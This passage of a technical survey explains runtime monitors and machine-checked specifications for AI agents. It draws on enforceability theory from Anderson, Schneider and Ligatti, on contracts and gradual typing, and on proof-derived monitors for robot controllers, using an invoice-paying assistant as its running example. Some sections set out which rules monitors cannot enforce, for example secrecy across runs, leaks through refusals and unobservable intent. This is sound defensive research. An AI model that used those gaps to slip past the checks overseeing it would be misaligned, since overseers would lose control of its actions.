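# Machine-checked specifications enforced by runtime checks on AI agents

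## Which rules a monitor can enforce: results from 1972 to 2013

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or paying an invoice, and requests each one through a *tool call*. Developers can write a *specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of what the agent must or must not do, and have a machine check proofs about it. While the agent runs, a *monitor* can enforce such rules. It sees each action that a program requests before it happens, and allows or refuses it.

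Engineers still use the requirements for monitors set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a single computer, and feared that someone with a proper account would write hostile programs. The study's expert panel recommended that every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program should pass through a "reference monitor", which compares it with a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

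The mechanism must be tamper-proof because it protects nothing if hostile users can alter it. It must also be invoked every time, because if designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. Size matters because nobody can certify a mechanism without some way to establish that it works in every case. Anderson tried these requirements on a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. If the operating system was itself the monitor, it had to be small, but it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software. Penetration exercises had already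 succeeded against it.

Anderson did consider one case tractable on the machines of the day, a query system that checks every reference to its database and whose users can only send queries. An agent with a fixed set of tools is close to that case. For example, an assistant built on a language model might read a company's mail and files, pay its invoices and write to its suppliers. If it can act only through four or five tools, one checkpoint in front of them covers everything it does. If it also has a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, it is like a user who can write any program, and it can send a message in any way the operating system offers.

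### Monitors that can only stop a run

Anderson's requirements don't specify which rules a monitor could enforce beyond a list of permitted references. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) answered that question for monitors that watch a run step by step and terminate it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far in the run, not about what the program will do later or might have done on other inputs. This excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse the program's text.

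A trace t is the finite or infinite sequence of events in one run, and T is the set of all traces that a program can produce. Schneider defines a policy as a predicate P on such sets, so P(T) is true or false of the program as a whole. The definition is deliberately broad, since defining policies as whatever a monitor can check would have made his theorem a tautology.

What the monitor lacks then narrows P down. It has only one trace in front of it, so its verdict must come from some test p on single traces:

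P(T) ⇔ (∀t ∈ T: p(t))

A policy of this form is a *property*. The monitor also cannot count on the future. Suppose that a finite trace u fails the test, while some longer trace beginning with u passes. The program may stop at u, so a monitor that waits for the repair risks ending up with a violation. It has to forbid u, and with u everything that would have followed. If u·s stands for u continued by s:

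¬p(u) ⇒ (∀s: ¬p(u·s))

And a monitor that rejects a trace must do so at some moment, after finitely many events. With t[..i] for the first i events of t:

¬p(t) ⇒ (∃i: ¬p(t[..i]))

Put the last two lines together and the result is the definition of a *safety property* that Leslie Lamport had given in 1985:

¬p(t) ⇒ (∃i: ∀s: ¬p(t[..i]·s))

In words, every bad trace contains a moment after which no continuation can make it good. No monitor of this sort can enforce a policy that lacks this property. Access control policies have the property, since a trace is bad from the moment somebody attempts a forbidden operation. The policy "nobody waits forever" does not, because any wait, however long, can still end.

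A safety property still holds when a monitor forbids more runs. Several monitors in a row therefore enforce all of their rules, and a team can write and check each rule separately. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than its owner wanted without violating the original one. The extreme case is a rule that permits no runs, which is safe but useless.

Schneider also defines the machine that enforces the policy, the *security automaton*. It has a countable set Q of states, a subset Q₀ of initial states, a countable set I of input symbols (the events), and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which maps each state and event to the set of possible next states. The automaton starts with Q₀ as its current set. At each event, it replaces the current set with the union of δ(q, event) over every q in that set. If the result is empty, the automaton rejects and the monitor stops the run. Schneider's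 example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs two states. In "no file read yet", every event is permitted, and a file read moves the automaton to "file read". In "file read", every event except a send keeps the automaton there, and a send has no transition, so the automaton rejects.

The example has only two states but is still easy to get wrong. Schneider points out that it captures the informal rule only if every way of sending a message counts as a send, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Whoever writes the rule therefore has to meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

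Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation instead of terminating it, and concluded that allowing them does not change which policies are enforceable. For an agent, termination may seem drastic, and the natural response to a forbidden tool call is an error message that lets the model try something else.

### Monitors that can also insert and suppress actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) allowed the monitor to also suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert an action the program never requested. Its analysis assumed that every program eventually stops. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) dropped that assumption.

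Their edit automaton has a transition function δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}), where Q is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Given a state and a requested action, it returns a new state and either an action to perform or the empty sequence "·", which tells the monitor to discard the request. All other operations combine these two moves. The automaton accepts an action by performing it and then discarding the request, and it halts the program by discarding every request from then on.

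A monitor counts as an enforcer here only if it is *sound*, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves a run that already obeys the rule unchanged or outputs an equivalent one. Without transparency, a monitor that refuses everything would qualify for nearly every rule. If transparency requires the output to match such a run event for event, monitors that can only halt a run enforce exactly the safety properties that permit the empty run and whose test on finite traces is computable. This result slightly sharpens Schneider's boundary.

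An edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, because it can hold actions back, report to the program that they succeeded, and release them once the whole sequence so far is legal, as a database does with a transaction. It can enforce any computable *infinite renewal property* that permits the empty run. An infinite renewal property is a rule that an infinite trace satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Every safety property is of this type, and so are some other rules, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". For the invoice assistant, a company might require that each payment have a matching ledger entry, in whichever order the two arrive. A monitor that can only refuse actions must require the entry first, but an editing monitor could hold the payment until the entry appears and then release both.

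If every run ends, the result is stronger: edit automata can enforce every computable rule that permits the empty run. An agent's runs normally do end, but the monitor must also be able to pretend that an action has happened. In Ligatti and colleagues' e-mail example, a monitor cannot pretend to have sent a message, let the program receive the reply, see whether the program misuses it, and then decide not to send the message. Nor can it insert an action that needs a secret key it lacks, which would rule out inserting payments that only the assistant's owner can sign. Much of what an agent does consists of asking the outside world for something and acting on the answer, so I suspect that few systems could use the full theorem, and that safety properties remain the rules a monitor can dependably enforce.

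### Rules that a monitor cannot compute

Schneider's three conditions don't state that the monitor must be able to carry out the test p. To do so, it needs an algorithm that decides p for every finite trace and always finishes. Viswanathan made this requirement explicit in a 2000 thesis, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider built a fuller theory on it in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* in 2006.

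Their model shows why the requirement is necessary. The monitor can read the program's text, because that text is the first event of every trace. One could then define p(t) to mean "the program that produced t eventually halts". p(t) has the same value for every beginning of a given trace, so it meets all three of Schneider's conditions. Yet "eventually halts" is the standard example of a rule that no monitor can enforce. Only the fourth condition excludes it, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

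With that condition in place, the candidates for monitoring are the *co-recursively enumerable* policies: those for which some procedure rejects every violating program in finite time and may run for ever on a compliant one. Checks made entirely before the run reach only the decidable policies, a strictly smaller class. "Never write to the boot sector of the disk" separates the two. Nobody can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever do so, yet a monitor has only to wait for the attempt and block it. (Systems that require a proof with every tool call can admit rules that no monitor can decide, because checking a given proof is a finite job.)

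Hamlen and colleagues then found that the four conditions still admit rules that a monitor cannot enforce. A monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce "no program may terminate", although that rule meets all four conditions. Timing can also be a problem. Suppose that a service lends out a resource, cannot take it back, and lends it to another program as soon as the first borrower announces that it has finished. The rule is that such announcements must be true. To enforce the rule at the announcement, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. A check at the later use is easy to compute but comes too late, since two programs may by then hold the resource. The four conditions cannot distinguish these two checks because both accept and reject exactly the same programs. The solution is to require that the combined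 behavior of the program and the monitor satisfy the rule.

### Events that a monitor can see and not prevent

Schneider had already noticed a safety property that his monitors cannot enforce. The rule "No user waits more than N seconds for the resource" is violated at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. The rule becomes enforceable if the wait is measured in execution steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps.

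Basin and colleagues (2012; journal version 2013) address this difficulty with a general theory. They divide events into those that the monitor can control and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable. These conditions generalise the definition of a safety property. Roughly, an event that the monitor cannot stop must never turn a trace that complies with the policy into one that violates it. They also study, for several specification languages, whether an algorithm can decide if a given policy is enforceable, and show how to construct the enforcement mechanism when it is.

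An agent's monitor controls outgoing tool calls, but it can at best record incoming mail, the passage of time and what a bank does with an order it has accepted. The monitor can therefore enforce "No payment before two managers have approved it" by blocking the payment that would break the rule. It cannot enforce "Every approved invoice is paid within thirty days", because that rule is broken when the deadline passes, and the monitor cannot prevent that.

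### Why secrecy compares several runs

Suppose that the assistant can read the company's bank balance and writes to a supplier, "We will pay on Friday." Nothing in this trace shows whether the balance influenced the message. To find out, one must ask what the assistant would have written had the balance been different and everything else the same. If the answer is "We will pay next month", the supplier has learned something about the balance. For a program whose output depends only on its inputs, the rule reads:

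∀t, t′ ∈ T: if t and t′ have the same non-secret inputs, they contain the same outside mail

A language model also draws random numbers, so for an agent one has to hold those fixed as well, or compare probabilities.

The formula mentions two traces, and no test on one trace at a time can replace it. Schneider shows this by removing traces from a set. The set of all conceivable traces satisfies secrecy because no value in it correlates with any other. If only the traces in which the message matches the secret remain, the set violates secrecy, even though every remaining trace was in the original set. Removing traces never causes a violation of a safety property, and a halting monitor can only remove traces. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later used the name *hyperproperties* for sets of sets of traces, which are what Schneider's predicates on sets describe. Secrecy in the form above belongs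 to a relatively simple class of hyperproperties, in which two finite traces are enough to demonstrate a violation.

Hamlen and colleagues describe a policy that can be enforced by rewriting a program but not by monitoring it. A directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to decide whether two behaviours are equivalent. Running the program twice in parallel does not solve the problem, because two runs can be equivalent without matching step for step, and the monitor might wait forever for one to catch up. Rewriting the program so that every directory listing omits the file does enforce the policy. Compliant programs behave as before and the others can no longer violate the policy, so nobody has to decide which programs comply. The counterpart for an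 agent is to remove the secret from a tool's result before the model receives it.

That doesn't help when the assistant needs the secret for its work. The usual approach is then to enforce a stricter rule about single traces, using information-flow labels. The system marks data as confidential, copies the mark to anything derived from that data, and blocks outside mail that carries the mark. The crudest version is Schneider's two-state automaton, which forbids outside mail after any confidential read. This rule implies secrecy if mail is the only way for data to leave, because two runs that differ only in the secret are identical up to the first confidential read, and neither sends outside mail after it.

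Once the assistant has looked up the bank balance, the monitor also refuses every harmless message, such as one telling a supplier that the invoice has arrived. Attaching labels to individual values reduces such refusals in ordinary programs. It helps less with a language model, which mixes everything in its context, so the cautious assumption is that everything the model writes after reading a secret is confidential. Label systems built for agents have to deal with this problem. A refusal can also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) observes that an agent can learn from a "permission denied" that the file it asked for exists.

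### Five rules for the invoice-paying assistant

The rule "the payments in one run never add up to more than 5,000 euros" is a safety property, and the monitor needs to store only a running total. Schneider warns that rules about sums can require unbounded memory, but here the total can never pass the limit, so the memory is bounded. If refunds count and the rule requires only that the net total be within the limit when the run ends, it is no longer a safety property, because a later refund can bring an overspent run back within the limit. A monitor that can only refuse payments would then enforce the stricter rule that the total never exceeds the limit. The monitor can observe but not control fees that the bank adds afterwards, so it must leave room for them.

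The two-state automaton exactly enforces the rule "no outside mail after a confidential read." Most of the effort goes into defining which files are confidential, which addresses are outside, and what counts as mail, which should probably include the free-text reference line on a bank transfer.

No finite trace violates the rule **"every request is eventually answered"**, because any unanswered request might still get its answer. A monitor that can only refuse actions therefore cannot enforce it. Editing does not solve the problem in general. Ligatti and colleagues show that a similar rule, "every resource that a program opens it eventually closes", is not a renewal property once there are two or more resources, because a run can close each of them in turn and still always have one open. The same is true of overlapping requests. If the deadline is set in steps, the rule becomes a safety property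 that a monitor can satisfy by halting the assistant, but the person waiting still gets no answer. If the deadline is set in hours, the monitor does not control the clock. It can still insert a holding reply or alert a human before time runs out, which is useful if the company counts that as an answer.

A monitor that judges single traces cannot exactly enforce the rule that secrets never influence mail. It can enforce a ban on mail after a confidential read, or a finer rule that uses labels, but either one will refuse some messages that the original rule would allow.

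A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the payment was what the user wanted" if the events it observes don't show what the user wanted. This problem comes before any question of safety or computability. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks the computing power to prevent a violation from one that cannot observe the relevant events. In the second case, no other monitor would do better with the same events. For example, two runs can contain the same instruction, invoice and transfer, though one user meant this supplier and the other meant a different one with a similar name. The designer can add an observable event by making the assistant show the payee and the amount and wait for a confirmation. "No payment without a matching confirmation" is then an easy safety property to enforce, but it only guarantees that somebody pressed the button, which is weaker than the original rule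 whenever people confirm without reading.

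## Turning types and specifications into checks: 2002 to 2022

Schneider's automaton starts from a rule already written as states and transitions. Programming-language researchers worked on an earlier step, in which a programmer writes a logical condition beside a program and a compiler or library determines which code tests the condition and when that code runs.

A condition on a plain value is easy to check. Suppose the invoice-paying assistant pays through a function called `pay`, which accepts only amounts between 0 and 500 euros. The compiler inserts a test at the start of `pay` and, if the specification also restricts the result, another just before `pay` returns. Programmers call such conditions a *contract*, and languages such as Eiffel had them long before 2002. Which test fails shows whether the caller supplied a bad argument or `pay` produced a bad result. *Contracts for Higher-Order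 Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) extended contracts to functions that take other functions as arguments, where it is not obvious when to test or which function is at fault.

### Conditions on a function passed as an argument

Suppose the company's payment library has a function `settle`, and the assistant must give it another function, `f`. For each open invoice, `settle` calls `f` with the invoice number and pays the amount `f` returns. The assistant wrote `f`, so it is *untrusted code*, about which nobody has proved anything. The specification requires `f` to return an amount between 0 and 500 for every invoice number from 1 upwards.

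`settle` cannot test this when it receives `f`. There are infinitely many invoice numbers, and no algorithm can establish such a condition for every function by reading its code. Trying a few numbers would not help much, since `f` might read its answers from a file, or return 50 now and 5,000 after a global setting changes. The library's author could test the calls to `f` inside `settle`, but `settle` may also store `f` or pass it to other code, which then calls it without a test.

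Findler and Felleisen delay the test until somebody calls `f`. Their contract checker gives `settle` a wrapper in place of `f`, and the wrapper tests each argument on its way in and each result on its way out. They define the wrapper in a small typed language of their own. In Python it would look like this:

```
def wrap(contract, x, p, n):
    if is_flat(contract):
        if contract.test(x):
            return x
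        raise Violation(p)
    return lambda y: wrap(contract.range,
                          x(wrap(contract.domain, y, n, p)),
                          p, n)
```

A flat contract is a test on a plain value. A function contract has a domain for the argument and a range for the result, and either may itself be a function contract. `p` names whoever is responsible for the values that `x` produces, and `n` names whoever is responsible for the values that `x` receives.

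*Inv* is the test "at least 1", *Amt* is the test "between 0 and 500", and *Any* is a test that always succeeds. The contract of `settle` is (Inv → Amt) → Any, and the library exports `wrap(contract, settle, "library", "assistant")`.

1. The contract is a function contract, so `wrap` tests nothing yet. It returns a new function, which is the only version of `settle` that the assistant can call.
2. The assistant calls this version with `f`. The inner call to `wrap` now applies the contract Inv → Amt to `f`, with the two names swapped, because `f` came from the assistant. Again it tests nothing, and `settle` receives a wrapped `f`.
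3. `settle` calls the wrapped `f` with invoice number 17. The wrapper tests 17 against Inv, with "library" as the name to blame. The test succeeds and `f` runs.
4. `f` returns 900. The wrapper tests 900 against Amt, the test fails, and the program stops with `Violation("assistant")` before `settle` can pay anything.

If `settle` had called the wrapped `f` with 0, the test in step 3 would have failed and blamed the library, and `f` would never have run. Findler and Felleisen state the general rule by counting arrows. The function with the contract is responsible for a flat test that is to the left of an even number of arrows, and the function's caller is responsible if the number is odd. Inv is to the left of two arrows and Amt is to the left of one. The code gets the same result by swapping `p` and `n` each time it enters a domain. With an agent, the name in the error helps determine the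 next step, since the model can try to repair its own `f` but a developer has to repair the library.

The delay means an error can surface long after the mistake. Findler and Felleisen give an example from DrScheme, a programming environment whose plug-ins add panels to the preferences window. A plug-in registers a function that builds its panel, and DrScheme calls the function only when the user opens the window. The contract requires the new panel to be the first child of its parent, so that the panels appear in a predictable order. Without wrappers, the programmer who wrote the preferences code would have to find every place that calls such a function, including places in other people's code. A wrapper attaches the test to the function, so the test runs wherever the function is called. The error message then has to report both where the violation was detected and where the contract was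 set up.

Contracts can also relate a result to its argument. One for square roots can require that the square of the result be within 0.01 of the argument. The checker constructs the test on the result before the function runs, so that test can store a copy of some state and compare it afterwards. DrScheme uses this to stop a plug-in from removing or reordering the panels of other plug-ins. (Later systems let contracts consult a record of past events.)

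Findler and Felleisen proved that a program compiled with wrappers behaves as their definition of contracts requires. They also point out that a type checker's guarantee covers all runs of the program, whereas a contract's covers only the run in which the tests take place.

### Proving what a compiler can and testing the rest

Some of these tests are unnecessary. If a program computes an amount as the smaller of 200 and another number, it doesn't need to test that the amount is at most 500. Flanagan (2006), in *Hybrid Type Checking*, proposed that the compiler first try to prove each condition and insert a test only if it cannot determine whether the condition holds.

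He writes his conditions as *refinement types*, which narrow a type by a logical condition. For example, {x : Int | 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 500} is the type of integers between 0 and 500. A value of type {x : B | s} can go wherever the program expects {x : B | t} if s implies t for every x. Flanagan allows any Boolean expression of the programming language as s or t, so no algorithm can decide every such implication. He therefore runs a theorem prover with a time limit and distinguishes three outcomes:

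- If the prover finds a proof, the compiler leaves the code unchanged.
- If it finds a refutation, the compiler rejects the program.
- If time runs out, the compiler accepts the program but inserts a *cast*, written ⟨S ▷ T⟩, which tests at run time whether the value of type S also belongs to T.

When S and T are function types, the cast builds a wrapper like Findler and Felleisen's, with one cast on the argument and one on the result.

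Flanagan's example is a function that copies an n-by-m matrix into a one-dimensional array, which must have size n × m. If the code allocates an array of size n × m, the proof is trivial. If it allocates m × n, the proof depends on the fact that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If a weak prover runs out of time, the compiler adds a cast that compares the array's size with n × m on each call. This cast always succeeds, so it only slows the program slightly. If the programmer writes m × m by mistake, the prover may find a counterexample by trying a few numbers, and the compiler reports the error. If the prover finds none, the cast catches the error the first time the two sizes differ.

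Flanagan proves that the inserted casts never fail in a program whose types are correct, so the program behaves exactly as it would without them. In an incorrect program, either the compiler or a cast detects each violation. A better prover catches more errors at compile time instead of run time and removes casts, without any change to the program.

Hybrid type checking can be inconvenient for data from untrusted code. If the assistant supplies a plain integer and `pay` expects an amount between 0 and 500, the prover easily refutes the claim that every integer lies in that range, so the compiler rejects the call instead of adding a test. The programmer has to write the cast explicitly, which Flanagan's language allows. Sage, a functional language that Knowles, Tomb and colleagues built around hybrid type checking, also has a type called Dynamic for values about which the program states nothing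 in advance. Dynamic suits a language model's output better, because the compiler can then add a cast where the program needs a more precise type.

### Which conditions a cast can test

Flanagan's conditions are expressions that return true or false, so a cast can check them by running them, although they may not finish. *Proof-oriented languages*, in which programmers write specifications beside programs and a machine checks the proofs, also allow conditions that cannot be run, such as "for all integers". Tanter and Tabareau (2015), in *Gradual Certified Programming in Coq*, added casts to such a language. Coq, now called Rocq, normally requires a proof with every value of a refinement type, so a programmer who supplies 5 where the type is {n | n < 10} must pair it with a proof that 5 < 10. With casts, the programmer can write `?5` instead, and Coq tests the condition and constructs the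 proof when it evaluates the expression. Evaluating `?15` yields a failed cast that records the value and the false condition, and later code cannot extract the number from it.

Coq already had a command, *admit*, that postpones a proof by making Coq accept a statement without evidence. But Coq never tests the statement afterwards. A programmer can use *admit* to pass off 15 as a number below 10, and the rest of the program will then compute with 15.

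A cast works only if the condition is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always finishes and returns a proof of the condition or a proof of its negation. Coq assembles most of these procedures automatically. For example, it can combine procedures for P and Q into one for "P and Q", and it can use a procedure for comparing two numbers to build one for comparing two lists of numbers. A condition that is already proved needs no procedure, so programmers can prove part of a specification and leave the rest to a test. They can also replace a slow procedure with a faster one for a different condition, if they prove the two conditions equivalent. If Coq finds no procedure, it rejects the cast before the program runs.

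Tanter and Tabareau show what happens to "for all" with a small compiler for arithmetic expressions. Its specification is that for every expression e, the compiled program returns the same value as direct evaluation of e. Coq rejects a cast to this condition, because there are infinitely many expressions. They therefore move "for all" out of the condition:

{f | ∀e: correct(e, f(e))} becomes ∀e: {p | correct(e, p)}

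The first type describes a compiler together with a proof that covers every expression. The second describes a function that takes any expression e and returns a program p that is correct for e. A wrapper can check the second type one call at a time. The example compiler puts operands in the wrong order. The check passes for 2 + 2, but on a subtraction, direct evaluation gives 1 and the compiled program gives 0, so the cast fails. Each check runs the compiled program and evaluates the expression, so it can take more computation than the call it protects.

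The same replacement turns "the assistant never pays more than 500 euros" into "this payment is at most 500 euros". This is a safety property, so checking each payment stops every violation, but the company no longer knows in advance that the assistant will never attempt a larger payment. The replacement doesn't help with secrecy, because checking secrecy requires comparing several runs.

A specification can also use "for all" over a finite range, and then a loop is sufficient. E-ACSL, the executable subset of a specification language for C programs, is built around this distinction. The full language, ACSL, belongs to the Frama-C analysis platform and allows quantifiers over all integers. E-ACSL requires bounds, as in this condition on an array of n payments:

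`\forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= 500`

The E-ACSL tool translates the condition into a C loop that stops at the first payment over 500. Even for such a simple condition, the translation has to handle two differences between logic and C. Integers in the specification never overflow, so the generated code uses a library for large numbers wherever C's arithmetic might give a wrong answer. Logic also assigns some value to `a[i]` even when i lies outside the array, but reading that memory in C is an error, so the generated code first checks that the access is valid.

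"There exists" causes a different difficulty. A program can search for an example, but the search never ends if the range is infinite and contains none. If the range is finite, a loop is again enough, so a monitor can check "there exists an approval for this payment" by searching a database of approvals. The monitor can also require the assistant to name the approval, then look up that one record and check that it matches the payment. The remaining option is to find an equivalent condition without "there exists", as researchers did for data whose type includes its size.

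### Lists whose length is part of their type

In a language with *dependent types*, a type can depend on a value. For example, "list of exactly five numbers" can be a type, written here as Vec 5. A function that removes the first element can have the type Vec (n+1) → Vec n for every n. It doesn't need to test for an empty list, because no empty list has type Vec (n+1). Python and OCaml programmers normally use a plain list type without a length, so when their code calls such a function, a conversion step must test that the list isn't empty and convert it to a Vec.

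*Dependent Interoperability* (Osera, Sjöberg and Zdancewic, 2012) describes a language with a simply typed half and a dependently typed half, separated by explicit boundaries. Suppose simply typed code passes a list of two numbers to a dependently typed function that prints lists of length five. The list consists of an element attached to a shorter list, so its dependent type gives its length as the shorter list's length plus one, here 1 + 1. The boundary turns into a *guard*, which compares the computed length, 2, with the required length, 5. They differ, so the program stops with an error. If they had matched, the guard would have let the converted list through.

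No guard is needed in the other direction, because a list with a known length is always an acceptable plain list. Osera and colleagues prove that the combined language is type-safe. They let types depend on numbers and other plain data, such as the length here, but not on functions, because a guard would then have to decide whether two functions are equal.

Dagand, Tabareau and Tanter (2018), in *Foundations of dependent interoperability*, carried out the conversion inside Coq and proved it correct there. They begin with a function *forget*, which turns a Vec n into a plain list. A plain list l comes from some Vec n exactly when:

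∃v : Vec n such that forget(v) = l

A search for v would be a poor way to test this. But the condition is equivalent to length(l) = n, which a program can decide by counting. The conversion from l to a Vec n therefore has three steps:

1. Compute length(l) and compare it with n. If they differ, return an error.
2. If they are equal, pair l with the proof of length(l) = n that the comparison produced.
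3. Turn this pair into a Vec n. This step cannot fail, because the proof excludes every list of the wrong length.

The programmer writes the conversions between the pair and the Vec n, proves that each undoes the other, and supplies a function that computes the length. The library uses these to derive conversions for functions. For example, it turns the function that removes the first element of a Vec (n+1) into one on plain lists that returns an error for an empty list. It can also give the dependent type to an unproved function that does the same job on plain lists. It then checks on each call that the result is one element shorter than the input.

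The tests matter because proved code can still crash when unchecked code calls it. Dagand and colleagues consider a proved interpreter for a stack machine, in which the type of each instruction records how many values it needs on the stack. Coq can *extract* the interpreter, translating it into OCaml and discarding the proofs. OCaml's types cannot express the stack size, so the extracted code uses an unchecked cast and takes two values from the stack without testing whether they are there. Calling it with an "add" instruction and an empty stack causes a segmentation fault. The proof was correct, but it applied only to callers that Coq had checked.

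The repaired version checks its inputs in an order that follows from the types. It first measures the length of the list that represents the stack, then checks whether the instruction is valid for a stack of that size, and only then runs the proved interpreter and converts the result back to a list. The library chooses this order automatically, although the original function took the instruction first. An "add" on an empty stack now raises an exception with the message "invalid instruction".

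The two Coq systems report failures differently. Coq has no exceptions, so Tanter and Tabareau represented a failed cast with an axiom. The axiom supplies a value of any refinement type, including types that have no values, which makes Coq's logic inconsistent. They accepted this because the usual alternative, returning either a value or an error, would force all code that might use a cast to handle both. Dagand and colleagues returned either a value or an error, so their logic stays consistent. During extraction, they turned errors into OCaml exceptions so that ordinary OCaml code could call the functions as usual.

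In the 2018 design, a conversion must accept every valid list. An earlier version, *Partial Type Equivalences for Verified Dependent Interoperability* (2016), also allowed conversions that reject some valid data, and the 2018 article keeps these as a separate option for conditions that are slow or impossible to decide. The programmer supplies a simpler test and proves that it implies the real condition. For "this list contains a zero", the test might check only the first k elements. This takes a fixed amount of time but wrongly rejects a list whose first zero comes later. A monitor similarly rejects some acceptable behavior when it enforces a stricter rule than its owner wanted, but here Coq has verified that the rule is stricter.

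In Dagand and colleagues' approach, the extracted program can still perform unsafe operations if ordinary code passes it a function with side effects, such as one that changes a global variable. Functions in Coq have no side effects, and the proofs rely on that.

### What the checks cost

A test that compares two numbers takes almost no time. Wrappers can take much more, because they run on every call, and a function that crosses a boundary repeatedly can gain a new wrapper each time. *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa et al., 2016) measured the slowdown in Typed Racket, where programmers can add types to an untyped program one module at a time and contracts protect typed modules from untyped ones. The paper tested every combination of typed and untyped modules in each benchmark program, so a program with ten modules had 1,024 versions. In several programs, the worst combinations ran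 more than a hundred times slower than the untyped original. The slowdown depended mostly on where the boundaries fell, and was worst when heavily used functions or data structures crossed them.

Bauman and colleagues replied in *Sound Gradual Typing: Only Mostly Dead* (2017). They ran the same benchmarks with Pycket, an experimental Racket compiler that optimises code while it runs, and it removed more than 90 percent of the overhead on typical programs. The contracts stayed the same, so much of the overhead had come from how Racket executed them. Still, a program that runs a hundred times slower than the original would remain about eleven times slower after a 90 percent cut in overhead.

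These figures probably overstate the problem for an agent's tool calls. Typed Racket's worst cases involve huge numbers of very short calls, whereas an agent often waits a second or more for the model between requests, so a few comparisons add no noticeable delay. The figures are more relevant when the agent writes programs that call a protected library in a loop, or when each check must go through a large data structure.

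Proving more before the program runs, as Flanagan suggested, also reduces the overhead of run-time checks. *Gradual verification* applies his idea to specifications of programs that modify data structures in memory. The programmer marks a specification as incomplete, and the verifier may assume whatever else the proof needs, as long as the assumptions don't contradict what the programmer wrote. It then generates run-time checks for those assumptions. *Gradual C0* (2022) describes such a verifier for C0, a small, safe version of C used in teaching.

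The verifier uses symbolic execution, which means it goes through the program with symbols in place of actual values and records what must be true at each point. When it cannot prove a condition, it translates the symbolic expression back into a test in C0 source code and records which branches lead to the unproven condition. If the proof fails only for invoices in a foreign currency, for example, the program runs the test only for those invoices. Some tests concern permission to read or change a part of memory, so the running program has to track which permissions each piece of code has.

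*Gradual C0* adapted Takikawa and colleagues' method to compare programs at many stages between no specification and a complete one. Its run-time overhead was on average 11 to 34 percent lower than that of a purely dynamic approach, which tests every condition even if the verifier has proved it. A program that the dynamic approach slows down by ten seconds would therefore still be slowed down by 6.6 to 8.9 seconds. The gain is moderate because some conditions can't be proved from an incomplete specification and must be tested at run time.

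Leaving out a run-time check is safe only if a proof actually covers it. An older design for gradual verification had a soundness proof but gave too little guidance on implementing and optimising the checks, and the tools based on symbolic execution had none. *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (Zimmerman, DiVincenzo and Aldrich, 2023) supplied a proof that covers the symbolic execution, the reduced set of checks and the running program together. While formalising the method, the researchers found a soundness bug in an existing gradual verifier and worked out how to fix it. A bug of that kind can let a program pass the verifier and all its run-time checks and still violate its specification.

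## Monitors derived from proofs for learning controllers: 2014 to 2022

Contracts and casts check values the program already has, such as an amount, a list or a function's result. A rule such as "the robot never hits the wall" concerns what happens after a command reaches the motors, so checking the command requires a model of how the robot moves. From 2014 on, researchers proved that a model obeyed such rules, derived run-time checks from the model and its proof, and placed the checks around unverified controllers, including some that were still learning.

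### A braking rule and its proof

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used a small robot that drives straight at an obstacle and has to stop in time. Its top speed V is 25 cm per second. Its controller reads the distance d and chooses a speed v at least once every ε = 0.22 seconds. In that time the robot can cover at most εV = 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm, so the rule is to drive only if d is at least 5.5 cm. This model describes one cycle:

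```
( (?d ≥ εV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  v := 0 );  t := 0;
{ d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε }
```

A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails the test doesn't count. `v := *` gives v an arbitrary value, and ∪ lets the controller take either side, so it may always stop. The second line models the physics, in which the distance shrinks at speed v and the clock t runs for at most ε before the next cycle.

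Programs of this sort belong to *differential dynamic logic*, which covers systems that combine software with continuous motion. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. If *ctrl* stands for the first line, *plant* for the second, and the star for any number of repetitions, the safety theorem is:

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

The proof is by induction over the cycles. Suppose d ≥ 0 when a cycle starts. If the controller stops the robot, d doesn't change. If it drives, d is at least εV at the start of the cycle, and the robot covers at most εV before the controller runs again, so d is still at least 0. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. For models as simple as this one, it usually finds the proof steps itself once somebody supplies the condition that every cycle preserves.

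The model assumes that the robot stops instantly. The real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, and Bohrer and colleagues built that margin into the measured distance. A model of a car would have to include the braking distance v²/2b, which is 40 metres for a speed v of 20 m/s and a deceleration b of 5 m/s².

The theorem doesn't fix the speed, so any software, including a learning controller, may choose any speed the model permits.

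### From the model to an arithmetic check

The theorem is about the model, and the robot's software and surroundings may behave differently. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method, first published in 2014, for deriving tests of whether a running system still behaves as its model allows. Testing d ≥ 0 directly would be useless, because that test fails only after the robot has hit the obstacle.

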